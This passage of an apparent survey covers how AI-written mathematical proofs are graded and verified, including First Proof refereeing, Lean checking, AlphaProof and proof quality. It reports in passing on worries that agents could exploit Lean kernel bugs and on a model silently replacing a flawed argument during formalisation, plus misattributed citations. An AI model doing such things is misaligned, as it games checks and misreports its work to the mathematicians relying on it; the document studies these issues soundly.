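| Is the end result correct? | 93.7% |
| Did the model understand the problem? | 81.5% |
| Did it make useful progress? | 75.9% |
| Did it invent facts? | 74.4% |
| Did it misunderstand a concept? | 74.0% |
| Did it make a mistake in calculation? | 70.4% |
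| Did it show insight? | 68.9% |
| Is the logic faulty? | 66.7% |

Graders nearly always agreed about the end result, which is close to something a program could check. The 66.7% agreement on faulty logic may be little better than chance, since graders who assigned that label at random to 30% of solutions would agree 58% of the time. The table leaves out pairs in which a grader chose "Not Sure" or "N/A", so it probably omits some of the hardest cases.

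The disagreement about insight is understandable because mathematicians differ on what counts as insightful. It is more surprising that graders often disagreed about calculation errors, since an equation is either right or wrong. Some graders may have missed a mistake, while others may have noticed it but classified it as a conceptual or logical error. The figures don't show how often each happened, and clearer definitions of the error types would help only with the differences in classification.

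Schmitt and colleagues expect their main grades to be more reliable than this, because the person who set a problem usually knows the area better than a second person grading the proof. That is plausible, and such knowledge would prevent some mistakes about the literature. But because the setter gives the main grade, a published score usually depends on one person's reading.

For QEDBench, Gonzalez and colleagues had 48 experts with doctoral-level training grade over 1,300 proofs that five models wrote for 272 problems from university courses. The grading took more than 1,000 hours, or about 45 minutes per proof. Two experts graded each problem's solutions whenever possible, and a third settled any disagreement. Each proof therefore has a single score that other researchers can use, but that score doesn't show whether the first two experts agreed.

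QEDBench scores each proof 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 0.9 or 1. A score of 0.9 counts as a pass and means the proof is complete apart from minor faults of explanation. Many of the proofs at 0.75 look sound but contain a subtle, fatal gap, such as confusing two kinds of convergence. In analysis, models had average scores as high as about 0.88, even though a smaller share of their proofs passed. A reader who saw only the average could easily overestimate how many proofs were valid.

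The graders' own standards also affected the scores. Their rubric allowed a proof to leave out steps that a specialist would find trivial, but they routinely took off 0.5 to 0.75 points when a model used an advanced theorem to avoid the central derivation. Gonzalez and colleagues regard this as a natural demand for rigour, which it may well be, but it was stricter than the baseline standard the graders had been asked to apply.

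### First Proof: the ungraded round

Most of these benchmarks use problems with known solutions, some of which may have appeared in a model's training data. In February 2026, eleven mathematicians started First Proof to test AI systems on problems from their own research, for which they had unpublished proofs of at most five pages. They posted ten problems with encrypted answers and gave companies and the public a week to try them.

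The organisers had no funding and no formal grading process. Participants discussed the solutions on a message board. OpenAI ran an internal model on all ten problems. After expert feedback, it believed that at least five of the proofs were right, according to The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI* (2026). OpenAI acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness was hard to establish without expert review. *First Proof Solutions and Comments*, by Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, later presented the organisers' own proofs and discussed the best responses from public systems.

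The Harvard Mathematics Department's *First Proof’s second batch of math problems test AI* reports that the AI systems together solved at least six problems. But the organisers found some solutions nearly impossible to check, and it wasn't always clear how much a human had helped. They concluded that next time they would have to run the systems themselves and pay experts to read the results.

### First Proof: the refereed round

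*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes the second round, which ended in June 2026. Mathematicians again supplied unpublished problems, now with proofs of up to eight pages. They wrote a statement in advance about each problem's novelty and difficulty, and agreed not to work for AI companies during the project. An expert checked every human proof.

In April, the organisers tried the candidate problems on several good public models, with a limit of 30 minutes. They dropped two problems whose solutions followed quickly from published work, and none of the models solved any of the remaining ten. Scores would therefore probably have been higher on an unfiltered set.

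The organisers tested four systems between May 28 and June 1. Each had 24 hours, no human help and one chance to submit. One was OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro on its own. The other three were harnesses, programs that call a model many times and have it check and revise its work: ProofCouncil from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University, the UCLA Moonshot Harness, and Princeton's Momus.

Thirty referees then met at Harvard for two days. The editors replaced the systems' names with random animal names and gave each solution to two or three referees. Referees could ask each other to clarify the mathematics but had to reach their own judgements. They chose among four verdicts:

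- Essentially flawless: any remaining disagreement is about style.
- Minor revisions: there are a few errors that are easy to correct.
- Major revisions: the strategy has a flaw that needs significant work.
- Reject: the strategy is not clearly salvageable.

The first two counted as passes. To separate minor from major revisions, the editors told referees to ask whether the fix would be so obvious to a mathematician in the field that nobody would need to check it. Both graders of the √6 proof could answer yes, even though one gave it 6 points and the other 3. The question works well for school mathematics, where everyone knows the repair, but in research, finding out whether a gap is easy to fix can itself be a research problem.

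The editors combined the referees' recommendations into one verdict for each solution.

| System | Essentially flawless | Minor revisions | Major revisions | Reject | Passes | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 6 | $3,186 |
| UCLA Moonshot | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 5 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | $117 |
| Momus | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 | 1 | $1,014 |

ProofCouncil has only nine verdicts because errors in OpenAI's service stopped it from answering the sixth problem. Momus also had technical faults, according to its developers. Seven of the ten problems received a passing answer from at least one system, but *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey by a group that includes developers of the UCLA system, rightly warns against reading this as a 70% score for any one system.

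Spending more on computing sometimes made little difference. ProofCouncil spent $951 on a geometry problem, and its solution was rejected. *ProofCouncil* (2026) reports an average of about $350 per problem, compared with about $12 for ChatGPT 5.5 Pro. Grading was expensive too. If all thirty referees worked both days, each of the 39 solutions took about a day and a half of expert time, which costs far more than having ChatGPT write one. In Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*, Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, called grading an AI's solution "kind of a painful, thankless task".

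### What the referees found

The referees' reports show why reading took so long. One rejected proof, about a random process, cited a theorem as if it held everywhere, but it holds only "almost everywhere", a technical term that permits exceptions. The whole difficulty of the problem lay in those exceptions, and the editors thought a non-expert would struggle to find the mistake. In the geometry problem, ChatGPT attributed a theorem to a real paper by the mathematician who had set the problem, but the paper doesn't contain it. The theorem was almost the same as the statement ChatGPT had to prove.

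The systems tended to prove the routine parts in great detail and hurry through the hardest step, so the amount of detail in a proof was a poor guide to whether it was complete.

An answer key could not have been used to score the third problem, which asked for which probabilities p a certain inequality always holds, because the complete answer is unknown. The human solution covered only extremely small values of p. ProofCouncil proved the inequality for a different set of values, some of which appeared to be new, and found counterexamples for others. All three referees recommended minor revisions. Momus proved part of the same result but wrongly conjectured that the inequality held for no other values, and its answer was rejected. To compare these partial answers, the referees had to judge how much each one contributed.

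The referees did not always agree. On the first problem, one considered ProofCouncil's proof essentially flawless, while another wanted minor revisions because some passages were hard to follow. ProofCouncil's solution to the eighth problem relied on a claim wrongly attributed to the literature, and the referees debated whether the solution deserved major revisions or rejection. They thought the claim was probably true and spent a long time looking for a proof, but concluded that proving it would take substantial work. One referee placed ChatGPT's solution to the tenth problem between major revisions and rejection.

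In these examples, both verdicts are on the same side of the pass line, so the disagreement would not have changed the number of passes. But some solutions were close to the line, and Scientific American gave the best system's score as "six or seven". *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, 2026) reported six and ranked UCLA ahead of ChatGPT, although both had five passes under the editors' verdicts.

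Some verdicts also depended on what the organisers chose to count. The referees agreed that UCLA's solution to the seventh problem was too badly written to publish, but under the rules a correct and comprehensible proof could not be graded below "minor revisions". Several solutions to the second problem closely followed a published proof by Richard Schwartz, in places line by line, without properly crediting him. A journal would probably have rejected one of them outright for this, but three passed because their mathematics was sound.

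The June results were out of date within four months. In October 2026, First Proof tested five systems on ten new problems, with proofs of up to twelve pages. First Proof (2026) announced that a new version of ProofCouncil solved nine for $1,888 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved seven for $36. Between them, the five systems solved all ten. The best system in June had produced passing proofs for six problems, but the problems and the scoring both changed between rounds, so the comparison isn't an exact measure of progress.

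The new scoring also took account of the referees' time. Correctness scores ran from −1 to 1, with 0.5 or more counting as correct, and referees scored exposition and attribution separately. A wrong proof could now lose points, while no answer scored zero. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) lists the remaining results: MerLean, an academic harness, solved four problems, Anthropic's Siege solved three, and Humanize, which used a model that anyone can download, solved none. Siege gave no answer to five of the ten problems, so the referees had five fewer proofs to read.

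## Does computer-checked proof supply the missing criterion?

In First Proof's June round, thirty referees spent two days judging 39 solutions. If the solutions had been formal proofs, a program could have checked every step, and everyone who ran it would have got the same verdict. For a fixed formal statement, a proof checker provides a criterion as clear as checkmate, but people still have to decide whether the formal statement expresses what they meant.

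### How Lean checks a proof

Mathematicians can't personally check every result they build on, so they tend to rely on people they know and journals they trust. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) presents Lean as a remedy. Lean is a proof assistant, a program people use to write and check formal proofs. Volunteers maintain Mathlib, a large library of definitions and theorems that new Lean proofs can use.

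Here is a short theorem in Lean, with its proof:

```
theorem swap_parts (P Q : Prop) : P ∧ Q → Q ∧ P := by
  intro h
  exact ⟨h.2, h.1⟩
```

The first line states that, for any propositions P and Q, "P and Q" implies "Q and P". The other two lines are tactics, commands that work on whatever remains to be proved. The tactic `intro h` assumes "P and Q" and names the assumption h, which leaves "Q and P" to prove. The last line proves it by taking the second part of h and then the first.

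Lean turns the tactics into a single proof term, here `fun h => ⟨h.2, h.1⟩`. This function takes a proof h of "P and Q" and returns a proof of "Q and P". Lean treats each statement as a type, like the types for numbers and text in an ordinary programming language, and a proof of the statement as a value of that type, so it checks the proof by checking the types. The second part of h, `h.2`, has type Q and the first part, `h.1`, has type P, so the pair has type "Q and P". Lean would reject `⟨h.1, h.2⟩` because its first part has type P instead of Q.

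Lean's kernel, a small program, does the final check of the finished proof term. It rejects any term of the wrong type, so nobody has to trust the tactics or the person or AI model that chose them. An author can mark a gap with `sorry` so that Lean can process an unfinished proof, but a complete proof can't contain `sorry`. It also shouldn't add axioms to the three that Mathlib normally uses.

The kernel itself can have bugs. Breitner (2026) writes in *Riemann con leche* that AI models became very good at finding them that year, and Lean's release notes list several fixes. Lean's developers recommend running several independently written checkers, since two programs are unlikely to share a bug. There are now 36 of them, including Breitner's con-leche, which has a formal proof of its own correctness. Breitner has not seen an AI agent try to exploit a kernel bug instead of proving the theorem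 unless someone asked it to, though some people worried that agents would.

Checking is also fast. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, recorded that all 175,187 modules of Alpöge's proof compiled on the day of its release. One independent checker processed the full proof in about 28 minutes.

### How proof search differs from a game

In training, a proof that the checker accepts can earn a reward of 1 and a failed attempt 0, without a referee. An accepted proof is in one respect better evidence than a chess win, because it is correct however the system found it, while a player can win at chess through an opponent's blunder.

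AlphaZero's self-play doesn't carry over easily to theorem proving, though. When a chess program plays itself, its opponent improves at the same rate, so the games remain a fair test. A theorem's difficulty is fixed, and a system that proves it on every attempt, or on none, learns very little from further attempts. A prover also needs a large supply of different statements to practise on, while every chess game starts from the same position.

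The choice of steps is also much wider. A chess position usually offers a few dozen legal moves, but a tactic is a piece of text that can introduce any mathematical object. To prove that there is a prime larger than n, for example, one can define p as the smallest prime factor of n! + 1. The number n! + 1 doesn't appear in the statement, so the prover has to come up with it.

A chess game always ends with a result, and even a loss is informative, but a failed proof search runs out of time without showing whether the statement is false, the approach was hopeless or the proof was one step from completion. Lean rejects an illegal step immediately, but a legal step can still be useless. If a proof takes 20 steps and the system picks a suitable one half the time, it will complete the proof about once in a million attempts. An untrained system that picks suitable steps less often may never receive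 a reward to learn from.

### How AlphaProof learned to find proofs

*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta et al., 2025) describes how Google DeepMind's AlphaProof dealt with these problems. AlphaZero started from random play, whereas AlphaProof's neural network first learned from a large collection of code and mathematical text, and then from about 300,000 steps in human-written Mathlib proofs. It could therefore complete some proofs before reinforcement learning began.

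To obtain enough practice problems, the researchers used autoformalisation, the machine translation of ordinary mathematical language into a formal one. A language model turned about 1 million problems into some 80 million Lean statements, so many problems had dozens of versions, some of them wrong. These mistranslations did little harm because the aim was to practise proving things, and it mattered little whether a statement matched the original problem. AlphaProof also tried to disprove statements, so if a translation left out a condition and made a theorem false, the system could still learn by disproving it.

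At each point in a proof, the network suggests promising tactics and estimates how many steps remain. A search then tries the suggestions in Lean, much as AlphaZero explores moves, and samples more tactics where the proof seems to depend on them. Each step lowers the score by one point, so shorter proofs score better. When a tactic splits the goal into parts that all need proof, only the longest part counts toward the score. If the parts take 3 and 7 steps, the score is −7, not −10, which encourages the system to divide the work evenly.

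When this search couldn't solve a problem, AlphaProof generated many variants of it, such as special cases and generalisations, and trained on those. The system may be able to prove a special case before it can prove the full theorem, which gives it some successes to learn from.

The main training took about 80,000 chip-days, equivalent to running 4,000 of Google's specialised chips for 20 days. The researchers then tested the system on past problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, leaving out geometry, and from the Putnam, an American competition for undergraduates.

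| Computing per problem | Olympiad problems solved | Putnam problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| 2 chip-minutes | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| 12 chip-hours | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| 50 chip-days, with training on variants | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| 500 chip-days, with training on variants | 58.3% | 56.1% |

AlphaProof used 360,000 times as much computing in the last row as in the first and solved roughly twice as many problems. Results also varied by subject. With the most computing, it solved 75.7% of the olympiad number theory problems but only 20.3% of the combinatorics problems, even though Lean checks proofs in both equally well.

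At the 2024 olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the five non-geometry problems, after experts had translated them into Lean by hand. One was the greatest-common-divisor problem whose answer is easy to guess. For problems like this, a language model proposed hundreds of answers, and AlphaProof quickly disproved most of the wrong ones before proving the right one. Another was the competition's hardest problem, which only five contestants solved. Each proof took two to three days. A separate system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem, which brought the combined score to 28 out of 42, one point short of a gold medal.

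### Formal proofs in 2026

General-purpose models have since produced much larger formal proofs. Typically, a model drafts Lean code, runs the checker and revises until Lean accepts the code. Liu (2026) lists the main results in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*. In August, OpenAI released ten research results, all with Lean proofs. In September, its agents proved in about 230,000 lines that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down in finite time when an external force acts on the fluid. Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed on November 20, the same day he and Tristan Buckmaster posted a proof for Navier–Stokes without the force. The Navier–Stokes proof has about 600,000 lines of Lean, but they had not released its numerical part when Liu wrote.

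AI systems also formalise proofs that people already understand, such as Maryna Viazovska's proofs of how densely equal spheres can fill space in 8 and 24 dimensions. According to EPFL's *Prof. Viazovska's proofs of sphere packing formalized with AI*, a system called Gauss helped a team that had already planned the 8-dimensional proof in detail. They finished that case in five days and the 24-dimensional one, which is over 200,000 lines long, in two weeks.

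The Navier–Stokes result from September shows that people can accept a theorem and still disagree about which question it answers. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) welcomed it as a solution to one of the Millennium problems, which carry million-dollar prizes. Liu objects that it doesn't solve the version of the problem without an external force, which mathematicians expect to be much harder.

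### Does the statement say what was meant?

Torres summarises four questions to ask of any Lean proof, which the mathematician Kevin Buzzard posted shortly before the Riemann release. Does the formal statement match the informal one? Does the code compile? Does it prove the stated theorem? Does it rely on a bug in the kernel? Programs can do nearly all the checking for the last three, but the first requires someone who understands both versions of the statement.

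Experts had already done this work for the Riemann hypothesis. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) reports adding the formal statement to Mathlib well before anyone had a proof, so nobody could have adjusted the statement to suit a proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how volunteers put that statement in a separate file and used two independent tools to confirm that Alpöge's code proves exactly that statement.

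A new statement has no such history, and a small slip can make it trivial. Suppose someone wants to formalise the twin prime conjecture, which says that for every number N there is a prime p greater than N such that p + 2 is also prime. They write:

```
theorem twin_primes (N : ℕ) :
    ∃ p : ℕ, p > N → Nat.Prime p ∧ Nat.Prime (p + 2) :=
  ⟨0, fun h => absurd h (Nat.not_lt_zero N)⟩
```

The symbol ∃ means "there exists", and the last line is a complete and valid proof. The mistake is the arrow, which makes the statement mean that there is a number p such that, *if* p is greater than N, then p and p + 2 are both prime. The proof uses p = 0. Since 0 is never greater than N, the implication is automatically true. The arrow should be `∧`, which would require p to be greater than N and both p and p + 2 to be prime. The slip is easy to make because the arrow is correct in statements about *all*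 numbers greater than N.

One way to catch it is to change the statement so that the intended claim is false, then see whether the proof still works. If we replace p + 2 with p + 1, the intended claim becomes that there are infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by 1. That is false, since one of any two consecutive numbers is even and 2 is the only even prime. Yet the same proof still works with p = 0, so the statement can't mean what its author intended.

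Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* applies a similar test to Alpöge's statements by removing their clauses one at a time. The release states its own versions of the hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, which are related to the function in the original hypothesis. In two of these, a strict inequality excludes known zeros that would otherwise make the statement false. An error that makes a statement false tends to be noticed because no proof turns up, but one that makes it trivial is more dangerous because the proof search succeeds. A system that tries thousands of statements and reports the ones it can prove will accumulate these trivial statements.

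A formal statement can also be accurate but leave out something people care about. Slides from the developers of Lean (2026) describe an AI system that rewrote zlib, a widely used data-compression program, and proved the new version correct. The theorem is that compressing data and then decompressing it returns the original. A program that left the data unchanged at both steps would also satisfy this theorem, without compressing anything. The new version also passed zlib's ordinary test suite.

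### Who checks the definitions?

A formal statement is only as reliable as the definitions it uses. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, measured how much of OpenAI's August release a person would have to read. The files containing only the statements came to 55.6 kilobytes, compared with 20.6 megabytes of proofs, a ratio of 1 to 379. But those files introduced 218 definitions of their own to state 38 theorems, often instead of using definitions that other mathematicians had already examined in Mathlib. OpenAI's records listed the release as reviewed by AI agents.

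One of the ten results was a counterexample to Connes's rigidity conjecture, which concerns when certain infinite groups can be recovered from algebras built out of them. A critic soon objected that the groups in the counterexample lacked a property that the conjecture requires. An OpenAI mathematician rebutted the objection, others questioned its origin, and the dispute was still unresolved four weeks later.

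Kallel and El Louadi take no side, but their account of the file largely answers this objection. The formal statement includes the disputed property, defined in the standard way, and Lean accepted the proof, so the groups have the property. Any remaining doubt must concern the file's other definitions, of which there are about twenty. One, for instance, considers only a restricted class of spaces, and an expert would have to say whether the restriction matters. The right specialist could read the 223-line statement in an afternoon, although comparing every definition with its usual meaning might take days.

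The paper argues that cheap proofs will make such specialists the bottleneck. The number of proofs a company can produce depends on its budget and the cost per proof, while the number experts can audit depends on their available hours and the time each audit takes. OpenAI reported a cost below $2,000 per problem, so $1 million would buy at least 500 attempts. If ten specialists could each spare three days a month and each audit took three days, they would audit ten results a month. Line-by-line refereeing used to include some of this work, because a referee who followed the argument would usually notice if the theorem's statement was odd.

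The audit time *a* can vary, however. Mathlib's statement of the Riemann hypothesis needed almost no new auditing in November, and anyone who proves something about the same functions can reuse its definitions. Kallel and El Louadi recommend using library definitions for this reason.

They also argue that no program could take over the audit. To compare a formal statement with an informal question mechanically, one would first need a formal version of the question, and someone would then have to check that version. So the process has to end in a judgement that isn't a formal proof, but it doesn't follow that only a human can make it. A language model can also read both versions, although, like a human, it can be wrong.

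Careful human projects have had similar problems. Thomas Hales led the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which is about how densely equal spheres can fill ordinary space. His accompanying text bounds the density of a packing inside a ball of radius r by π/√18 + c/r, where c is a constant. A later reader noticed that c could depend on the packing, though the intended statement needed one constant for all packings. The weaker version still gives the right limit for each packing as r grows, but it doesn't give a rate that holds for all packings.

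### Does the formal proof match the written one?

A paper's written proof can be wrong even when the Lean code that comes with it is valid. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) give an example in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*. They gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof that p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1, and asked for a Lean version. The faulty proof factorises p(x) as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, although p(0) is 1. The model returned a valid Lean proof using the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), so Lean verified the theorem but not the written proof.

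Lean checks only whether the code proves the theorem. A model that revises its code until Lean accepts it can therefore repair a bad argument or replace a good one without reporting the change, and it has a strong incentive to do so.

Bastounis and colleagues found such differences in OpenAI's September proof. One lemma in the paper concerns a function F and the solution N⁻¹F of an auxiliary equation. It bounds the size of the solution's derivatives up to order m using derivatives of F up to order m + 4:

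‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ C ‖F‖ₘ₊₄

The closest result in the Lean code needs derivatives up to order m + 5. The written proof sums an infinite series whose terms shrink like the inverse cube of the frequency, while the Lean proof uses the inverse fourth power, which requires an extra derivative. A bound involving the fluid's pressure also differs in both formula and method of proof.

Lean accepted a complete proof that uses the other bounds, so neither difference casts doubt on the theorem. Bastounis and colleagues also don't say that the written lemmas are false. But a mathematician who wants to use the stronger m + 4 bound elsewhere can't cite the Lean code for it, and someone has to referee the written proof in the usual way.

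The paper also proves that resolving every ambiguity in mathematical prose is harder than the halting problem (deciding whether any given program will eventually stop), which no program can solve. This worst-case result rules out a perfect translator for all possible texts, but ordinary papers may be much easier to translate, especially when their authors can say what they meant.

### What AI agents choose to formalise

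Translating a large theory involves many choices about what to define, which lemmas to state and what to rewrite. *Autonomous AI Agents Systematically Diverge From Human Preferences in Proof Formalization* (Gyevnár and DeDeo, 2026) compares how people and AI agents make these choices. Gyevnár and DeDeo took the histories of nine large Lean projects, with more than 6,000 recorded changes. At each point they gave the project as it then stood to Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2, told each model to "take the next step", and compared its edits with what people had done next.

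The agents mostly filled gaps marked with `sorry`. Between 59% and 92% of the definitions and lemmas they modified contained one, compared with 19% for the humans. The agents typically changed 84 to 150 characters at a time, while people changed 20. The agents also tended to avoid the middle of a proof, where many results depend on one another. People were 8 to 86 times as likely as the agents to delete something.

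Filling gaps was a sensible response to such a vague instruction, because a formalisation isn't complete until every `sorry` is gone. But human authors sometimes leave a gap on purpose while they decide how to organise the argument, and an agent that fills it may commit them to a structure they would have changed. The study measured where the agents worked, not whether their statements were faithful. Several newer versions had replaced its models by the time it was published, and a more specific instruction might have led the agents to choose differently.

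## What makes one correct proof better than another?

Two proofs of the same theorem can both pass a proof checker, and mathematicians may still strongly prefer one of them. Take the formula for the sum of the first n whole numbers:

1 + 2 + … + n = n(n + 1)/2

One proof that 1 + 2 + ... + n = n(n + 1)/2 uses induction. The formula holds for n = 1, since both sides are 1. If it holds for some n, adding n + 1 to both sides gives n(n + 1)/2 + (n + 1) = (n + 1)(n + 2)/2, which is the formula for n + 1. Another proof writes the sum forwards, writes it backwards underneath, and adds the columns. Each of the n columns adds up to n + 1, so twice the sum is n(n + 1).

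The induction is correct, but it needs the formula in advance and doesn't show where the formula came from. The pairing argument derives the formula. Pairing also works for any list in which each pair of terms equally far from the two ends has the same total, such as 1, 2, 4, 7, 9, 10, although the formula doesn't apply to that list.

Mathematicians want more from a proof than certainty. Ganesalingam and Gowers (2016), in *A Fully Automatic Theorem Prover with Human-Style Output*, point out that people still look for a proof of Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. Numerical evidence and heuristic arguments already leave almost no doubt that it is true. Mathematicians also value new proofs of old theorems. *Motivated proofs* (2020) adds that mathematicians prize proofs that show why someone would think of each step, because such proofs help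 readers with their own problems.

A proof's value also depends on the importance of its theorem, since even a perfectly clear proof of a routine exercise is not worth publishing. Lehalle (2026) reports in *When Proofs Are Abundant, What Is a Paper For?* that for most papers, much of the discussion with referees and editors concerns the author's choice of problem and approach.

### Thurston's answer

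The geometer William Thurston argued that mathematicians should judge their work by how far it helps people understand mathematics. In *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994), he discussed Appel and Haken's proof of the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ. The proof relied on a massive computer calculation and was very controversial. Thurston thought the critics had little doubt that the theorem was true or the proof correct, but wanted a proof people could understand.

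Thurston also explained why readability depends on the reader. One specialist can often explain a proof to another in minutes, while reading the paper takes hours or days. People also understand the same concept in different ways. A derivative can be the slope of a curve, a speed, or the best straight-line approximation near a point, and these differences start to disappear when someone translates the ideas into formal definitions. A Lean proof can therefore omit much of what he wanted mathematicians to communicate.

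Thurston had a personal stake in the question. *Mathematical Illustration* (2026) points out that he was replying to Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn, who had cited his work as an example of mathematics with too much intuition and too little published proof. Jaffe and Quinn's *Response to comments on “Theoretical mathematics”* (1994) objected that he had steered the discussion away from the reliability of the written record. Proof checkers now provide much of that reliability, but a proof with 17 million lines of Lean does not meet Thurston's standard until someone can explain its ideas.

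### Do mathematicians agree about good proofs?

If mathematicians agreed about which proofs were good, a panel of them could score proofs. *Beauty Is Not Simplicity* (Inglis and Aberdein, 2014) first examined which qualities mathematicians distinguish in proofs. Each participant thought of a proof they had recently read or refereed and rated how well eighty adjectives described it. The study then used factor analysis to group adjectives whose ratings tended to rise and fall together.

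People's judgments of proofs varied along four main dimensions: aesthetics, intricacy, precision and utility. Simplicity and beauty were almost unrelated, although many mathematicians have linked them. Proofs that people called explanatory tended to be precise, useful and not intricate, but being explanatory was only weakly related to aesthetics. A single score for quality would therefore have to weigh these dimensions against one another.

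In *Diversity in Proof Appraisal* (Inglis and Aberdein, 2014), 112 mathematicians rated the same proof, taken from a collection of especially beautiful proofs whose editors called it "simply the best". It shows that if finitely many points do not all lie on one line, some line passes through exactly two of them. The proof starts with the closest pair consisting of a line through at least two of the points and another of the points off that line. If the line contained three of the points, another such pair would be even closer, which is impossible.

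The mathematicians' ratings varied widely on all four dimensions and fell into three groups. The largest group, of 51 mathematicians, rated the proof highly for aesthetics, precision and utility, and low for intricacy. Another 25 found it useful but rated it low on the other three dimensions. The remaining 36 rated it low on all four.

Each person gave reasonably consistent answers for similar adjectives, so careless answering can't explain most of the spread. But some of the 36 may have been sparing with high ratings, and asking which of two proofs was better would have avoided that problem. Although the study covers only one short proof, it casts doubt on the common method in philosophy of presenting a proof as obviously explanatory and expecting readers to agree.

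Other evidence points towards more agreement. Johnson and Steinerberger (2017), in *The Universal Aesthetics of Mathematics*, found that people tended to make similar choices when matching mathematical arguments with paintings and pieces of music. But two people can agree that a proof feels like a particular piece of music and disagree about whether that makes the proof good. Agreement can also come from social influence. *Are aesthetic judgements purely aesthetic?* (Inglis and Aberdein) describes an experiment in which mathematicians' aesthetic judgements of proofs tended to conform to those of others. So a panel that discusses its scores may agree more without judging any better.

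### The Ganesalingam–Gowers experiment

In *A fully automatic problem solver with human-style output* (2013), Mohan Ganesalingam and the mathematician Timothy Gowers tested whether a program could write proofs that read like a person's. They wanted solutions that were "not just certificates of truth". They suspected that a proof explains more when readers can see how a person might have found it, so they designed the program to reason as people do.

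The program handled only routine problems, mostly about distances and open sets. A set is open if, for each point in it, all points within some distance of that point are also in the set. To prove that the overlap of two open sets is open, the program took a point in both sets, found a suitable distance for each set, and chose the smaller distance because it had to work for both. At every stage, it made the first possible move from an ordered list and never went back to try another. The moves were fairly easy to turn into sentences because they resembled human steps.

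Ganesalingam and Gowers asked an undergraduate and a PhD student to prove five of the theorems their program had proved, without telling them why. They posted all 15 proofs on Gowers's blog in random order and asked readers to comment and to give points for clarity and style. They hid the responses until the end so that readers wouldn't influence one another. Nobody suspected that a program had written any of the proofs.

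Readers still disliked the program's laborious way of describing distances, its failure to restate what remained to be proved, and its detailed explanations of how it chose each quantity. They criticised the human proofs too, but preferred them for most of the problems.

A second post revealed that a program had written one proof of each theorem and asked readers to identify that proof. They could say they were certain, unsure, or had no idea. The table combines the certain and unsure votes.

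| Problem | Votes | Chose the program | Chose the undergraduate | Chose the PhD student | No idea |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,260 | 50% | 22% | 18% | 10% |
| 2 | 476 | 57% | 25% | 9% | 9% |
| 3 | 377 | 43% | 28% | 17% | 13% |
| 4 | 322 | 50% | 25% | 14% | 12% |
| 5 | 368 | 61% | 18% | 8% | 13% |

Leaving out "no idea", 58% of the votes were right, compared with a third expected from random guessing among the three proofs, so readers could partly tell the difference. The "definitely" votes were only a little more accurate than the unsure ones, at 63% compared with 54%. Many votes arrived after the website Hacker News linked to the post. These changed the overall pattern only slightly, but on the third problem, the earlier voters had favored the undergraduate over the program by 55 votes to 49.

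The vote measured whether readers could recognise the program's writing, not how good its proofs were. Many readers noticed that one proof of each theorem ended with "we are done", a habit that has nothing to do with mathematical quality. Fooling a reader didn't show that a proof was good either, since the human writers had not been asked to write their best. The researchers also didn't know how many voters were mathematicians. The points for clarity and style in the first post came closer to measuring quality.

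Neither post tested whether readers learned anything. Researchers could test this by giving groups of students different proofs of the same theorem, then setting them all a new problem that needs the same idea. Kinnear and Inglis (2025), in *Does understanding moderate aesthetic appraisals of proofs?*, already assessed undergraduates' understanding of a proof in three ways. They found that self-reported understanding was moderately associated with how highly the students rated the proof's aesthetics.

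Human-sounding prose was better evidence of human-like reasoning in 2013 than it is today. Ganesalingam and Gowers found that they couldn't simply add natural writing to an existing theorem prover, but language models now write fluently regardless of how they find their proofs. In *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter* (2026), Gowers acknowledges that these models can prove interesting theorems without his group's insights into human reasoning, which removes one of the main motivations for the group's work.

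### From scarce proofs to abundant ones

In a July 2026 lecture, published as *Mathematics in the Age of AI* (2026), the Fields medallist Terence Tao noted that mathematicians have many goals, including solving problems, developing theories and training students. Progress on one used to bring progress on the others, so people could use solved problems as a proxy for the rest. Tao expects this connection to weaken if AI developers pursue only solved problems, which would be an example of Goodhart's law.

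Tao starts with the goal of solving as many problems as possible and repeatedly asks what it leaves out. Without verification, wrong proofs would count as successes. Verified proofs may be impossible to understand, and even a readable proof contributes little if nobody absorbs its ideas. Tao arrives at five stages, and evidence of success takes longer to collect at each successive stage.

| Stage | What has to happen | Possible evidence |
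|---|---|---|
| Generation | Someone or something produces a proof | A count of proposed proofs |
| Verification | Someone or something confirms that it is correct | A proof checker or referees |
| Exposition | The author makes it understandable | Expert readers, or tests of what readers learned |
| Acceptance | Other mathematicians digest and use it | Publication and later work, over years |
| Canonicalization | The result enters the standard theory in its best form | Textbooks and courses, often much later |

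AI has sped up the generation and verification of proofs most, so Tao expects a move from "proof scarcity" to "proof abundance", with unread proofs piling up before each later stage. Already, websites that collect open problems hold dozens of AI-generated proofs, many of which no expert has volunteered to check. Lehalle reports that several journals have stopped evaluating new manuscripts because they received so many automated submissions.

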